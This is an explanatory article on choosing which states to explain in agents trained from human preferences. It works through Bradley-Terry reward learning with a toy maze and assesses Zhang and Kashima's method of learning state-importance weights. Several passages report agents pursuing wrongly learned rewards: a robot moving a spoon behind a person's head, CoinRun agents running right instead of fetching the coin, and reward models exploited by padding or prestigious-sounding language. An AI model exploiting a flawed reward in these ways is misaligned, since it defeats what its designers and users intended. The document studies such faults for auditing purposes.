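# Choosing which states to explain in agents trained from human preferences

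## How an agent learns from preferences and what there is to explain

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward function inferred from people's choices between pieces of behaviour, so nobody has to write down what counts as success. People compare two short clips of the agent and pick the better one. From many such choices, a neural network called the reward model learns to score anything the agent does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught agents Atari games and simulated robot movement this way, with people judging less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which a reward would be hard to write by hand. Chatbot developers later adopted the method.

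The scores come without reasons. If an operator asks why the agent did what it did, a useful answer has to point to a particular moment in the run or a particular pair of clips. A run can contain thousands of moments, most of them irrelevant to the task, so someone has to choose which to explain. An explanatory sample is a state, step, run or response picked out for explanation, and a selection rule is the stated procedure for picking it. *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) observed that existing explanation techniques need samples to work on, and that the field had no systematic way of choosing them.

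### A maze with seven squares

A toy example is enough to fix the vocabulary.

```
      E
      D
A  B  C  F  G
```

The agent starts in A and should reach the goal, G. B is plain corridor and C is a junction. A one-way door north of C leads into D and E, which form a dead end. The run ends at G or at E.

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the square it stands on (in an Atari game, typically the last four screen images). An action is a move in one of the compass directions. A transition consists of a state, the action taken there and the next state, such as C→F. A trajectory is a whole run, and a segment is a short series of consecutive transitions from it. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

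A reward is a number attached to a single step. The agent is trained to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over the run, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that entering G earns 1, everything else earns 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the policy heads for the goal whenever it can. Then Q(C, east) is 0.9, because the reward is delayed by one step, and Q(C, north) is 0. The choice matters less in the corridor, where Q(B, east) is 0.81 and Q(B, west), which wastes two steps, is still 0.66.

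### From choices to a policy

In preference-based training nobody supplies that 1 for reaching the goal. The system has to recover something like it from choices, in a loop:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The system cuts segments from the trajectories and pairs them up. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds.
3. A person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. Their contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair.
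4. An optimiser adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the recorded choices.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it collects more predicted reward, and the new policy supplies the next trajectories.

Christiano and colleagues ran these processes at the same time, so their reward model kept changing while the agent learned. Zhang and Kashima instead use a fixed set of trajectories and choices collected beforehand, so at least the reward model to be explained stays the same.

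The fourth step needs a rule connecting scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Let R1 and R2 be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two segments. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 is then

P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2))).

Suppose segment 1 runs B→C→F→G and segment 2 runs B→C→D→E, and the reward model gives them totals of 2.0 and 0.5. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(0.5) is 1.65, the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1 is 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the person picks segment 1, which reaches the goal, but 1.70 if they pick segment 2, the dead end, and the optimiser then makes a much larger correction. Christiano and colleagues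 assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, which would lower the 0.82 to 0.79 and cap all predictions at 0.95.

The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. If we add 5 to the reward of every step in the maze, both three-step totals rise by 15 and P stays at 0.82. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero. A learned reward is low or high only relative to the rewards of other steps, so the minus sign in a reward of −0.3 does not make it a punishment.

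### What a label on a whole segment leaves open

The person in the example chose the route to the goal. Perhaps the arrival decided it, or perhaps the correct turn at the junction did. The totals of 2.0 and 0.5 fit either story, and also fit a reward model that has picked out no moment at all:

| What the rewards favour | B→C, C→F, F→G | B→C, C→D, D→E | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the goal | 0.1, 0.2, 1.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
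| Turning east at the junction | 0.1, 1.7, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| No particular moment | 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.0 and 0.5 |

Every row gives the choice a probability of 0.82 and has the same loss. This is because raising the reward of any step in the chosen segment lowers the loss at the same rate, 1 − P, and raising the reward of any step in the rejected segment raises the loss at that rate. The step B→C occurs in both segments, so its effects cancel and this comparison gives no information about its reward. More comparisons narrow down the possible rewards (comparing a clip of C→F with a clip of C→D would isolate the turn), but a few hundred labels spread over long runs leave much about the rewards undetermined.

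Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, saw something close to the bottom row in practice. On a simulated task in which a robot arm closes a box, a standard reward model gave almost the same reward to every step within a segment, and its curve looked quite unlike that of the true reward. They argue that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one is ahead, which is a little too strong. The rate 1 − P is 0.5 at a tie, 0.18 in the maze example and still 0.007 when the totals differ by 5, so the loss keeps separating the segments, but more and more weakly, and it never singles out a step.

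This matters because the agent usually does not learn from whole segments. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) stress in *PAWS* that most systems fit the score to segment totals but then query it one step at a time to train the policy. They instead update the policy on whole segments, which beat existing methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks. A per-step reward may be an accident of fitting even though it shaped the agent, so an explanation that reports it can describe the training correctly but misrepresent what the person cared about.

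Christiano and colleagues found that comparing clips takes people barely longer than comparing individual states and is significantly more helpful. Comparing whole runs makes it even harder to divide credit among the states. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of full trajectories and gives this difficulty as the likely source of noise in its results.

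People may also not choose between segments by adding up rewards. Under the reward of 1 for reaching G, the segments B→C→F and B→C→D both total zero, so the formula gives each a probability of 0.5, though most people would surely choose the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that choices follow regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Stepping through the one-way door loses an expected 0.9 in reward, and with regret in place of summed reward the same formula gives the first segment a probability of 0.71. Regret also fits recorded human choices better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that a model fitted to people's choices under the summed-reward assumption may have learned how good each decision was, which its users then mistake for a reward. Summed reward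 is still the most common assumption, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). A high number on C→F might therefore mean that F is a good place to be, or only that going east from C was the right decision.

### Prompts and responses

Language models trained from preferences follow the same scheme, with a prompt and a response in place of a segment. A person compares two responses to one prompt, and the reward model is fitted with the same formula and loss. Lambert lists three differences from the classic setting: the whole response counts as a single action, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward usually covers the response as a unit, without discounting. The ambiguity remains, because one number covers several hundred words and the label does not show which of them account for it.

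After a language model's initial training, developers now combine preference training with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. An explanation of the preference reward therefore covers only some of the reasons for a current chatbot's behaviour.

### Reward, predicted preference, action

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may want an explanation of the reward a state received, the preference the model predicts between two segments, or the action the policy took. These explanations differ even in the maze, for example in the table's top row, where the reward favours arrival.

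An explanation of a reward takes a single state or transition as its sample, such as F→G with its reward of 1.7. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give a good reason to examine the reward first. Watching a trained agent misbehave does not settle whether the reward model was wrong or the training on it failed. They also expect objectives to stay simpler than the increasingly capable policies that pursue them.

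Explaining a predicted preference requires comparing two segments. B→C has a reward of 0.1, so an explanation of rewards would list it, but it doesn't affect the preference because both segments contain it. In *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that explaining a score fails to explain a choice, though they study pairwise comparisons such as tennis results, not agents. People can prefer one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such a cycle because it gives each segment a single total, so an explanation of its prediction may be faithful to the model but not to the person's preferences.

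Explaining an action requires the state, the alternatives available there, and what follows from each. In the top row, both moves at the junction have a reward of 0.2, so the reward at C cannot explain why the agent goes east. The action values explain the choice because, with a discount of 0.9, going east is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.73 and going north is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Research on explainable reinforcement learning has focused mostly on policies. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts the field by what each method explains and counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of behaviour. The survey has no separate category for the learned reward. Some agents have no learned reward to explain. For example, *SP3O* (2026) updates the policy directly from segment preferences, so there are only actions to explain.

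### Techniques that start from a chosen input

A saliency map is a picture of how strongly each part of an input affects a model's output. One way to make one is to compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Another is to blur one region at a time and record how much the output changes.

A counterfactual input is an altered version of an original, made to find out which change would alter the output. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps and counterfactual inputs on a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. They trained the reward model by regression on the true reward, not on preferences. Saliency maps for six transitions showed that the model depended mainly on the picture after the move and hardly at all on the one before. The true reward depends on both, since the agent hides the block when it covers it. They guessed that the model's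 output depended only on whether a goal block was visible, and built transitions by hand to test this. The model returned a value near 1 when the block was deleted altogether, and about 0 when the agent covered one of two blocks. Yet a policy trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a two-goal version of the world, so the agent's behaviour there would not have revealed the fault.

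Text allows the same kind of test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes two responses with different rewards, proposes a feature that might account for the gap, then adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Plausible explanations often failed this test. For one reward model, features proposed by GPT-4o moved the reward in the expected direction after both edits in only about 36% of cases. An explainer trained on the outcomes of such tests reached 48%.

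Example-based explanations account for an output by pointing to related cases, often from the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, trace a language model's bad response to the human comparisons behind it. They search for a set of training comparisons that are close to the response in the reward model's internal features and whose weighted average reproduces it as nearly as possible. They explain the response by explaining its high reward, assuming that the reward model must have scored it highly because the language model produced it. This assumption is shaky because training also penalises drift from the original model, so a response with a middling reward can appear simply because the original model was already likely to produce it.

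All these techniques need an input, and choosing it is a separate decision. Michaud and colleagues had to choose which transitions to map and then invent others. Liu and colleagues do have a rule for selecting the responses they trace. They score the responses with publicly available reward models and take those below a threshold set with the help of human evaluations.

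## Why arbitrarily chosen samples mislead

Zhang and Kashima argue for a selection rule in three steps:

1. Only a few transitions in a long run matter for success at the task.
2. An explanation covers only the samples someone fed into it.
3. Samples picked without a rule will therefore seldom contain what drives success, and explanations built on them lack credibility.

Zhang and Kashima illustrate the scarcity of critical states with BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player's ship shoots down enemy craft. The agent has to make a decision when an enemy is in view, but it need not do anything in open space. The assumption of scarcity seems fairly safe for games like this, though they concede that it may need revising where the true reward is dense, meaning that most steps earn some reward. Agents built on language models seem to fall in between, since *CARL* (2025) rated around 10% of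 one search agent's states as highly critical to the outcome.

Arbitrarily chosen samples can mislead because an explanation drawn from one input often doesn't carry over to the next. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested saliency maps of agents that play Atari games, which explain policies rather than learned rewards. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and a popular account is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. A map of one frame supports this account by showing a bright patch at the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern, the tunnel moved and the bright patch did not move with it. They also collected 46 claims that other researchers had drawn from such maps, and found more direct experimental evidence for only 3.

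Suppose only 3% of transitions matter and someone draws ten at random from a large dataset. Each draw misses with probability 0.97, so all ten miss with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they need n draws such that 0.97ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.97 ≈ 98.4, or 99 draws.

| Share of transitions that matter | Chance that ten draws miss them all | Draws for a 95% chance of one |
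|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 3% | 74% | 99 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Drawing more samples helps little, because the reader still needs a selection rule to tell the about three relevant transitions in the 99 draws from the 96 irrelevant ones. Drawing whole clips improves the odds of including a relevant transition. If each transition has an independent 3% chance of being relevant, a clip of 60 transitions (the length Zhang and Kashima used) contains no relevant ones only 16% of the time. Relevant transitions more likely come in bunches, because an enemy takes several steps to approach, so a clip would miss them more often than that. Even when a clip contains relevant transitions, someone still has to find them.

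### Why the size of the reward is no guide

Explaining the states with the largest learned rewards, positive or negative, does not solve this problem, because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. If states X, Y and Z have rewards of −1, 0 and 3, their order by absolute value is Z, X, Y. Subtracting 2 from every reward gives −3, −2 and 1, and the order becomes X, Y, Z. Both versions predict the same choices between segments of equal length, because the constant cancels out of the comparison.

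Setting the mean reward to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives a single ranking, but that ranking depends on which transitions are used to compute the mean. If X, Y and Z are equally common, the mean is 0.67 and Z still ranks first. If Z makes up 80% of the data and the others 10% each, the mean is 2.3, the rewards become −3.3, −2.3 and 0.7, and Z ranks last by absolute value. The absolute value now measures how unusual a state's reward is, which may be worth knowing but is not the same as the state's importance.

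The argument requires segments of equal length. If one segment has three transitions and the other has two, subtracting 2 from every reward takes 6 from one total and 4 from the other, which changes the predicted probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, given unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The proof allows comparisons between a single transition and an empty fragment, which would reveal the transition's reward directly but would be impractical to ask a rater for.

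The constant can also harm the agent's behavior. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a grid world where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Adding 2 to the reward at every step leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but the agent now earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. The constant can change the best policy in this way when runs vary in length, but not when their length is fixed.

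The shift doesn't change the order when transitions are sorted by signed reward, highest first, but this ordering has another ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare only complete runs from the start, even unlimited comparisons cannot rule out a change to the reward called potential shaping. This change assigns each state a number Φ and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each transition (with discounting, the discount factor multiplies the first term). Over a whole run the additions cancel, except at the ends. In the maze, setting Φ to 1.5 at F and to zero everywhere else moves 1.5 of reward from F→G to C→F. That turns the reward function that favours arriving at the goal into the one that favours turning east at the junction. A different transition is now first in the list, and comparisons of complete runs cannot show which list is right.

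### Faults that ordinary samples hide

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues examined a grid-world reward model fitted to the true reward, which they had expected to be more faithful than one learned from noisy human data. Its output depended only on whether a goal block was visible. The training transitions came from an expert's runs in an 11-by-11 picture with one goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. In such runs the block disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it, so "the agent has reached the goal" and "no goal is visible" agree on every training transition. The model's outputs therefore closely matched the true reward on ordinary transitions, which hid the fault.

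Saliency maps of ordinary transitions raised the suspicion, but the inputs that confirmed it were made by hand. They do not appear in the data, so no rule for ranking the recorded states could have selected them. One was an image full of goal blocks, which received a large negative reward although the correct reward was 1.

The fault did little harm to the trained agents, even in the world with two goals, probably because reaching a goal there still earned a higher reward (about 0) than not reaching one (slightly below 0). Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a large positive number changes every output without affecting behaviour, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states is a small change that can alter the policy considerably. They also say their reward model would fail completely in a world where touching some object removed all the goal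 blocks. The model would reward the agent for touching that object, and the true return would be zero.

Their other surprise came from Atari games. Blurring parts of the screen in Seaquest showed that the score display affected the predicted reward most consistently. The displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward, so a model can predict the reward from a change in those pixels and ignore the rest of the game. In Breakout the display lags one step behind, and there the position of the ball mattered most. Hiding Seaquest's score made the predicted rewards much noisier, yet the effect on training was modest:

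| Seaquest | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Relative to the true reward, the learned reward did better with the score hidden (58% against 41%), but Michaud and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so this is weak evidence. Selecting the inputs where the reward output changes most will evidently turn up many harmless changes. Zhang and Kashima later masked the score display when they trained reward models on Atari games.

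In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found faults of the same kind in reward models trained on preferences, which Michaud and colleagues had not used. They fitted reward models to about 52,000 comparisons of simulated robot runs, using the true reward in place of a human judge. The models predicted between 93% and 98% of unseen comparisons correctly. But an arm trained on a learned reward to reach a target succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. For a robot meant to scratch an itch, the rates were 1% and 97%. The reward models scored these failing agents above the successful ones, so weak policy training did not explain the failures.

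A third robot had to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth. In most recorded runs the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth meant a better run. The reward model learned to give more reward for a smaller signed distance, when it should have used the absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

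### Typical, relevant and revealing samples

In the spoon example, a sample of states can be good in three ways. Typical samples show what is common in the data, here a spoon somewhere in front of the face. Relevant samples contain the moments on which success depends, such as the last stretch before the mouth, where the food arrives or spills. Revealing samples contain states where the learned reward differs from the intended one, here those with the spoon behind the head. A state can belong to more than one of these sets, but the sets may not overlap.

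Zhang and Kashima separate typical states from relevant ones. They consider ranking states by how often they appear, but reject this because frequency doesn't account for performance. In their conclusion, however, they object that ad hoc samples "might not represent the whole data distribution". This objection concerns typicality, and the standard remedy is random sampling. The scarcity argument counts against random samples only if the aim is to show what drives success. Random sampling follows an explicit rule, but that rule doesn't select for relevance. Hand-picked samples are worse because, without a stated procedure, nobody can tell which of the three sets they came from.

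Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also studied policies, and measured how seeing only one kind of moment affects viewers' judgements. They analysed answers from 77 people who watched short clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, and then judged where each agent needed practice. The gap between these judgements and where the agents actually died could range from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For one agent, the gap was 0.75 when the clips showed only rare situations, 0.16 when they showed only common ones, and 0.04 when they showed half of each.

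No single selection worked for every agent and every question. Sequeira and Gervasio warn that showing only good or only bad moments gives people wrong expectations. A summary with one clip of every kind also did poorly, perhaps because the variety confused viewers.

### Whether relevance is the right target

Zhang and Kashima count a state as important if it is essential to expert demonstrations. This definition suits someone who wants to know how an agent succeeds, but it is much less useful to an auditor, because a wrong objective can agree with the right one in those same states.

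The standard example is the game CoinRun, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts. The coin is always to the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. An explanation of the moment the agent reaches the coin, surely the most relevant moment of a run, would look fine under either goal. Explaining the agent's behaviour in a level with the coin somewhere else would help. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) similarly argued that examples used to teach people what a robot is optimising should come from situations where possible objectives would lead to different behaviour, because other situations can leave parts of the objective undetermined.

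Such situations may be rare even when they do occur. In experiments on policies, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of training levels in which a false goal and the true one call for different behavior. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels could learn the false goal when that share was around 1%. Choosing levels where the agent's regret was high made levels that distinguish the two goals appear much more often and prevented the error in most cases. This selection rule targets faults, but measuring regret requires the true reward, which nobody has written down in preference-based training.

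Failures of a trained agent can be rarer still. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the arithmetic above, a 95% chance of seeing a fall takes about 330,000 random episodes, more than the 300,000 used to train the agent. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and ran the final agent from the starting positions with the highest predicted risk. The median search then took 33 episodes to find a fall. This method works only if the final agent's failures are related to those of the earlier versions.

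Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because a released model answers far more requests than any test can cover. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts from a small test which bad behaviours will appear with up to a thousand times as many queries. Realistic examples of a rare behaviour are still difficult to find. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat simply sampling until the behaviour appears and fine-tuning the model on those samples, which takes more computation as the behaviour gets rarer. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) attributes reward models' errors to preference datasets that cover too few variations of a response. Its method searches for variants that are as good as the original response but receive the wrong reward, and retraining on them made the reward model more robust.

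Ordinary samples are worth examining because they can reveal common faults without a search. An explainer from He and colleagues found six likely ways to exploit one reward model, using only 50 pairs of responses the model had scored. These included padding, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. A random sample of 50 pairs will almost certainly include a fault that affects one pair in ten, but it has a 95% chance of missing a fault that affects one pair in a thousand.

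A fault in states the agent has never visited can still do harm, because training on the reward changes which states the agent visits. Tien and colleagues found that optimising a faulty reward drove the agent away from the reward model's training data and towards states where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. A spoon behind the head is rare in the recorded comparisons but may be common for the trained robot. It therefore makes sense to draw samples from the trained agent as well as from the preference data, though this would still have missed the fault in Michaud and colleagues' grid world, where the agent behaved well.

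## Learning the importance of states together with the reward

Zhang and Kashima build the selection rule into the reward model. Their model computes a reward and a separate importance weight for every state and learns both from the same recorded choices. The explanatory samples are the states whose weights have the largest absolute values. The approach assumes that a few states in each segment determine which segment a person prefers.

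### From a state to a predicted choice

The model goes from states to a prediction in five steps:

1. An encoder network turns each state s into a list of numbers, the vector e(s). For Atari images the encoder is a network suited to pictures, and for a robot's joint positions and speeds a few ordinary layers will do.
2. A weighting network takes e(s) and outputs a single number, the weight w(s), which can be negative.
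3. The model multiplies each state's vector by its weight and adds up the results. This gives one vector for the whole segment τ, c(τ) = Σ w(s) e(s).
4. The predicted return is the inner product of c(τ) with a reward vector v: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add. So G(τ) = v·c(τ). The entries of v are learned too, and all states share them.
5. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two segments' returns into a probability, as before.

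Multiplying out the fourth step shows what each state contributes to the return:

R(s) = w(s) × (v·e(s)).

The model therefore still adds up rewards over a segment, like the standard one, but each reward is a product of two factors, and training penalises the first. The reward also depends only on the state. In the maze, the agent could receive a reward for arriving at F but not for turning east at C. Zhang and Kashima consider this adequate for many tasks and say that adding actions would be straightforward.

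*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Human Guidance* (Zhang, 2023), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, presents the weights as an attention mechanism inside the reward function. Unlike most attention weights, they need not be positive or add up to one.

### Two penalties and a slow start

Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_ce + λ1 L1 + λ2 L2

L_ce = −(1/M) Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

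L1 = (1/M) Σ Σ |w(s)|

L2 = (1/M) Σ Σ (w(s_t) − w(s_t+1))²

M is the number of comparisons, y is 1 if the rater chose the first segment and 0 otherwise, and P is the predicted probability of that choice. The outer sums run over comparisons. The inner sums run over the states of both segments in L1 and over neighbouring states in L2. The constants λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the penalties.

L_ce is the usual cross-entropy loss. L1 is the sparsity term, which penalizes every nonzero weight. Because it uses absolute values, it pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight is, so weights that don't help the prediction can reach exactly zero. A squared penalty would push less as a weight shrinks, leaving many weights small but nonzero.

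L2, the smoothness term, penalises squared differences between the weights of consecutive states. It is needed because critical moments usually last several steps, but L1 treats each state in isolation. For five consecutive states, the weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) give a sum of squared differences of 2, whereas (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) give only 2/9. L1 is 1 in both cases. Zhang and Kashima write that with both terms only states with critical neighbours keep non-zero weights, but that is too strong, because an isolated weight of 0.1 adds just 0.02 to the squared differences. They also note that another penalty on the differences may suit other tasks better. The choice matters at the edges of an event. Under the squared penalty, rising from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 and rising in four equal steps adds 0.25, so the model can reduce the penalty by blurring the start of the event.

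When Zhang and Kashima first trained the model with both penalties from the start, nearly all the weights went to zero. They suggest that this happened because a newly initialised network outputs numbers close to zero, and the penalties then keep them there. The formulas support this explanation. Before the model has learned anything, P is about 0.5, and changing w(s) reduces the prediction loss at a rate of at most half of |v·e(s)|. The sparsity penalty increases at the rate λ1 as w(s) moves away from zero. If each weight could move independently, it would leave zero only if |v·e(s)| exceeded 2λ1, which is 0.2 for the largest λ1 they tried. But v and e(s) also start out small, and while w(s) is zero, that state contributes nothing to the updates of v or e(s), so their inner product doesn't grow.

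To fix this, Zhang and Kashima started both penalties at small values and increased them linearly to full strength. The model first learns to predict the choices with all its weights available, and the growing penalties then prune the weights it doesn't need. They chose the final λ1 and λ2 from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 by holding out 10% of the preferences for validation, then retrained the model on all the preferences.

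### What a weight can and cannot tell

Zhang and Kashima treat a larger absolute weight as a sign of greater importance. This interpretation has several limits that follow from their formulas but are not derived in their paper.

A high weight does not imply a high reward. Consider a segment of three states:

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w(s) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
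| Inner product v·e(s) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward R(s) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The selection rule picks the second state, which contributes nothing to the return. Training discourages such cases, because setting that weight to zero would lower the sparsity penalty without changing any prediction. They can still occur because the smoothness term keeps a state's weight up when the states on either side have high weights, and because the weighting network tends to give similar weights to states with similar vectors. Anyone showing a selected state could easily print the reward next to the weight.

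The size of a weight is also arbitrary. Halving all the weights in the table and doubling every entry of v changes the weights to (0, 1, 0.25) and the inner products to (10, 0, 2), but leaves the rewards, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. The segment's sparsity cost falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and its smoothness cost from 6.25 to about 1.56. Repeating the step brings both costs arbitrarily close to zero. So training can always lower the loss a little by shrinking all the weights together and scaling up v, without making the weights any sparser. How far the weights shrink depends on details such as the step size and when training stops.

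The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders. These networks represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them use the same kind of sparsity penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that scaling down the feature activations and scaling up the vectors they multiply can make the penalty arbitrarily small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls this a way to game the loss. Both papers fix the length of those vectors at one, which *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) lists among the standard responses.

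The lengths of both v and e(s) need to be fixed in Zhang and Kashima's model, because if only the length of v were fixed, the encoder could still double e(s). With both lengths fixed at 1, the inner product would lie between −1 and 1, and no state's reward could exceed its weight in absolute value.

Halving every weight preserves their order, but other changes can reverse it. Suppose two neighbouring states have rewards of 1 and 2. One model could produce these with weights of 1 and 2 and inner products of 1 and 1. Another could use weights of 2 and 1 and inner products of 0.5 and 2. The two models make the same predictions and incur the same penalties, yet they rank the states in opposite orders. Which model training produces may depend on the random starting values. Zhang and Kashima repeated their experiments five times but don't report whether the same states ranked highest each time.

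The sparsity term does have one advantage, which is that it makes the zero point of the reward less arbitrary. Adding a constant to every reward would make the reward, and hence the weight, non-zero in states where both were zero. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the version in which most states have zero reward.

If both lengths were fixed and the smoothness term ignored, the loss would be lowest when each state's weight equaled the absolute value of its reward. The weights would then be absolute rewards with a better-chosen zero. In practice they are evidently something else, since ranking by weight and ranking by absolute reward gave very different top states when Zhang and Kashima removed those states from expert data.

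### Comparisons without human raters

Zhang and Kashima used 17 offline datasets, meaning recordings made in advance. Eight come from *D4RL* (2020), a collection for testing offline reinforcement learning. Each of four simulated walking robots (Hopper, Walker2d, Halfcheetah and Ant) has a "medium" set, recorded from a partly trained agent, and an "expert" set. The other nine, one per Atari game, were recorded for *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) while agents trained for 200 million frames on each game.

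For each dataset, they drew 250 trajectories at random and cut three 60-step segments from each, giving 750 segments and 45,000 states. They then drew 5,000 of the roughly 281,000 possible pairs of segments, so each segment appears in about 13 comparisons on average.

A program, not people, generated three labels for each of these pairs from the true rewards, using the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated raters therefore choose by summed reward, with exactly the kind of noise the model assumes. This is a sensible way to test whether the method works when its assumptions hold, but it cannot show whether the weights would reflect what matters to people, who may judge by regret or by a single memorable moment.

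### Sixty states from BeamRider

On every dataset, at least half of the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which Zhang and Kashima take as confirming that the sparsity term works. This is weak evidence because the scale is arbitrary, and dividing all the weights by a large enough number would bring any set of them into that range. One would also need to know how large the other weights are.

A chart of the weights in BeamRider shows runs of consecutive states with similar values, as the smoothness term should produce. The weights are large in one stretch where a missile approaches the player's ship with enemies nearby, and near zero in another where the ship fires into open space.

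Zhang and Kashima then took 60 segments from the first ten trajectories, half of them used in training and half new. From each they picked the state with the largest absolute weight, looked at it together with the states just before and after, and sorted the results into categories. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| What the selected state shows | States | Judged critical |
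|---|---|---|
| The player's ship destroyed | 15 | Yes |
| Player has fired, enemies present | 10 | Yes |
| Enemies approaching | 7 | Yes |
| An enemy destroyed | 7 | Yes |
| Enemies and enemy missiles approaching | 2 | Yes |
| Player has fired amid enemies and missiles | 2 | Yes |
| An enemy destroyed amid enemies and missiles | 2 | Yes |
| Flying through open space | 7 | No |
| Only a flickering screen | 5 | No |
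| Player has fired into open space | 3 | No |

That makes 45 critical states out of 60, or 75%. Zhang and Kashima judged the states themselves, knowing that the method had selected all of them. They did not judge a random set of states for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the 75% is due to the weights. If enemies are on screen half the time, a random selection would also do fairly well. But taking one state from every segment puts the method at a slight disadvantage, because a segment spent entirely in open space has no critical state.

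In the largest category, the player loses a ship. The true reward in BeamRider is the points scored, and losing a ship doesn't reduce them, so the simulated raters never penalised the loss directly. A segment with a loss may still score lower because the player shoots down fewer enemies in the meantime, and the reward model could have learned this. Alternatively, these states may have a large weight and hardly any reward. The categories are based on weights alone, so they don't show which explanation is right.

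Zhang and Kashima conclude from the exercise that the reward model locates the start of events poorly and fails to separate things that happen together. When the player loses a life, the weight peaks after the life counter has dropped, not when the missile hits. When a ship is destroyed, the screen flickers, and the model gives high weights to some states in which only flickering is visible.

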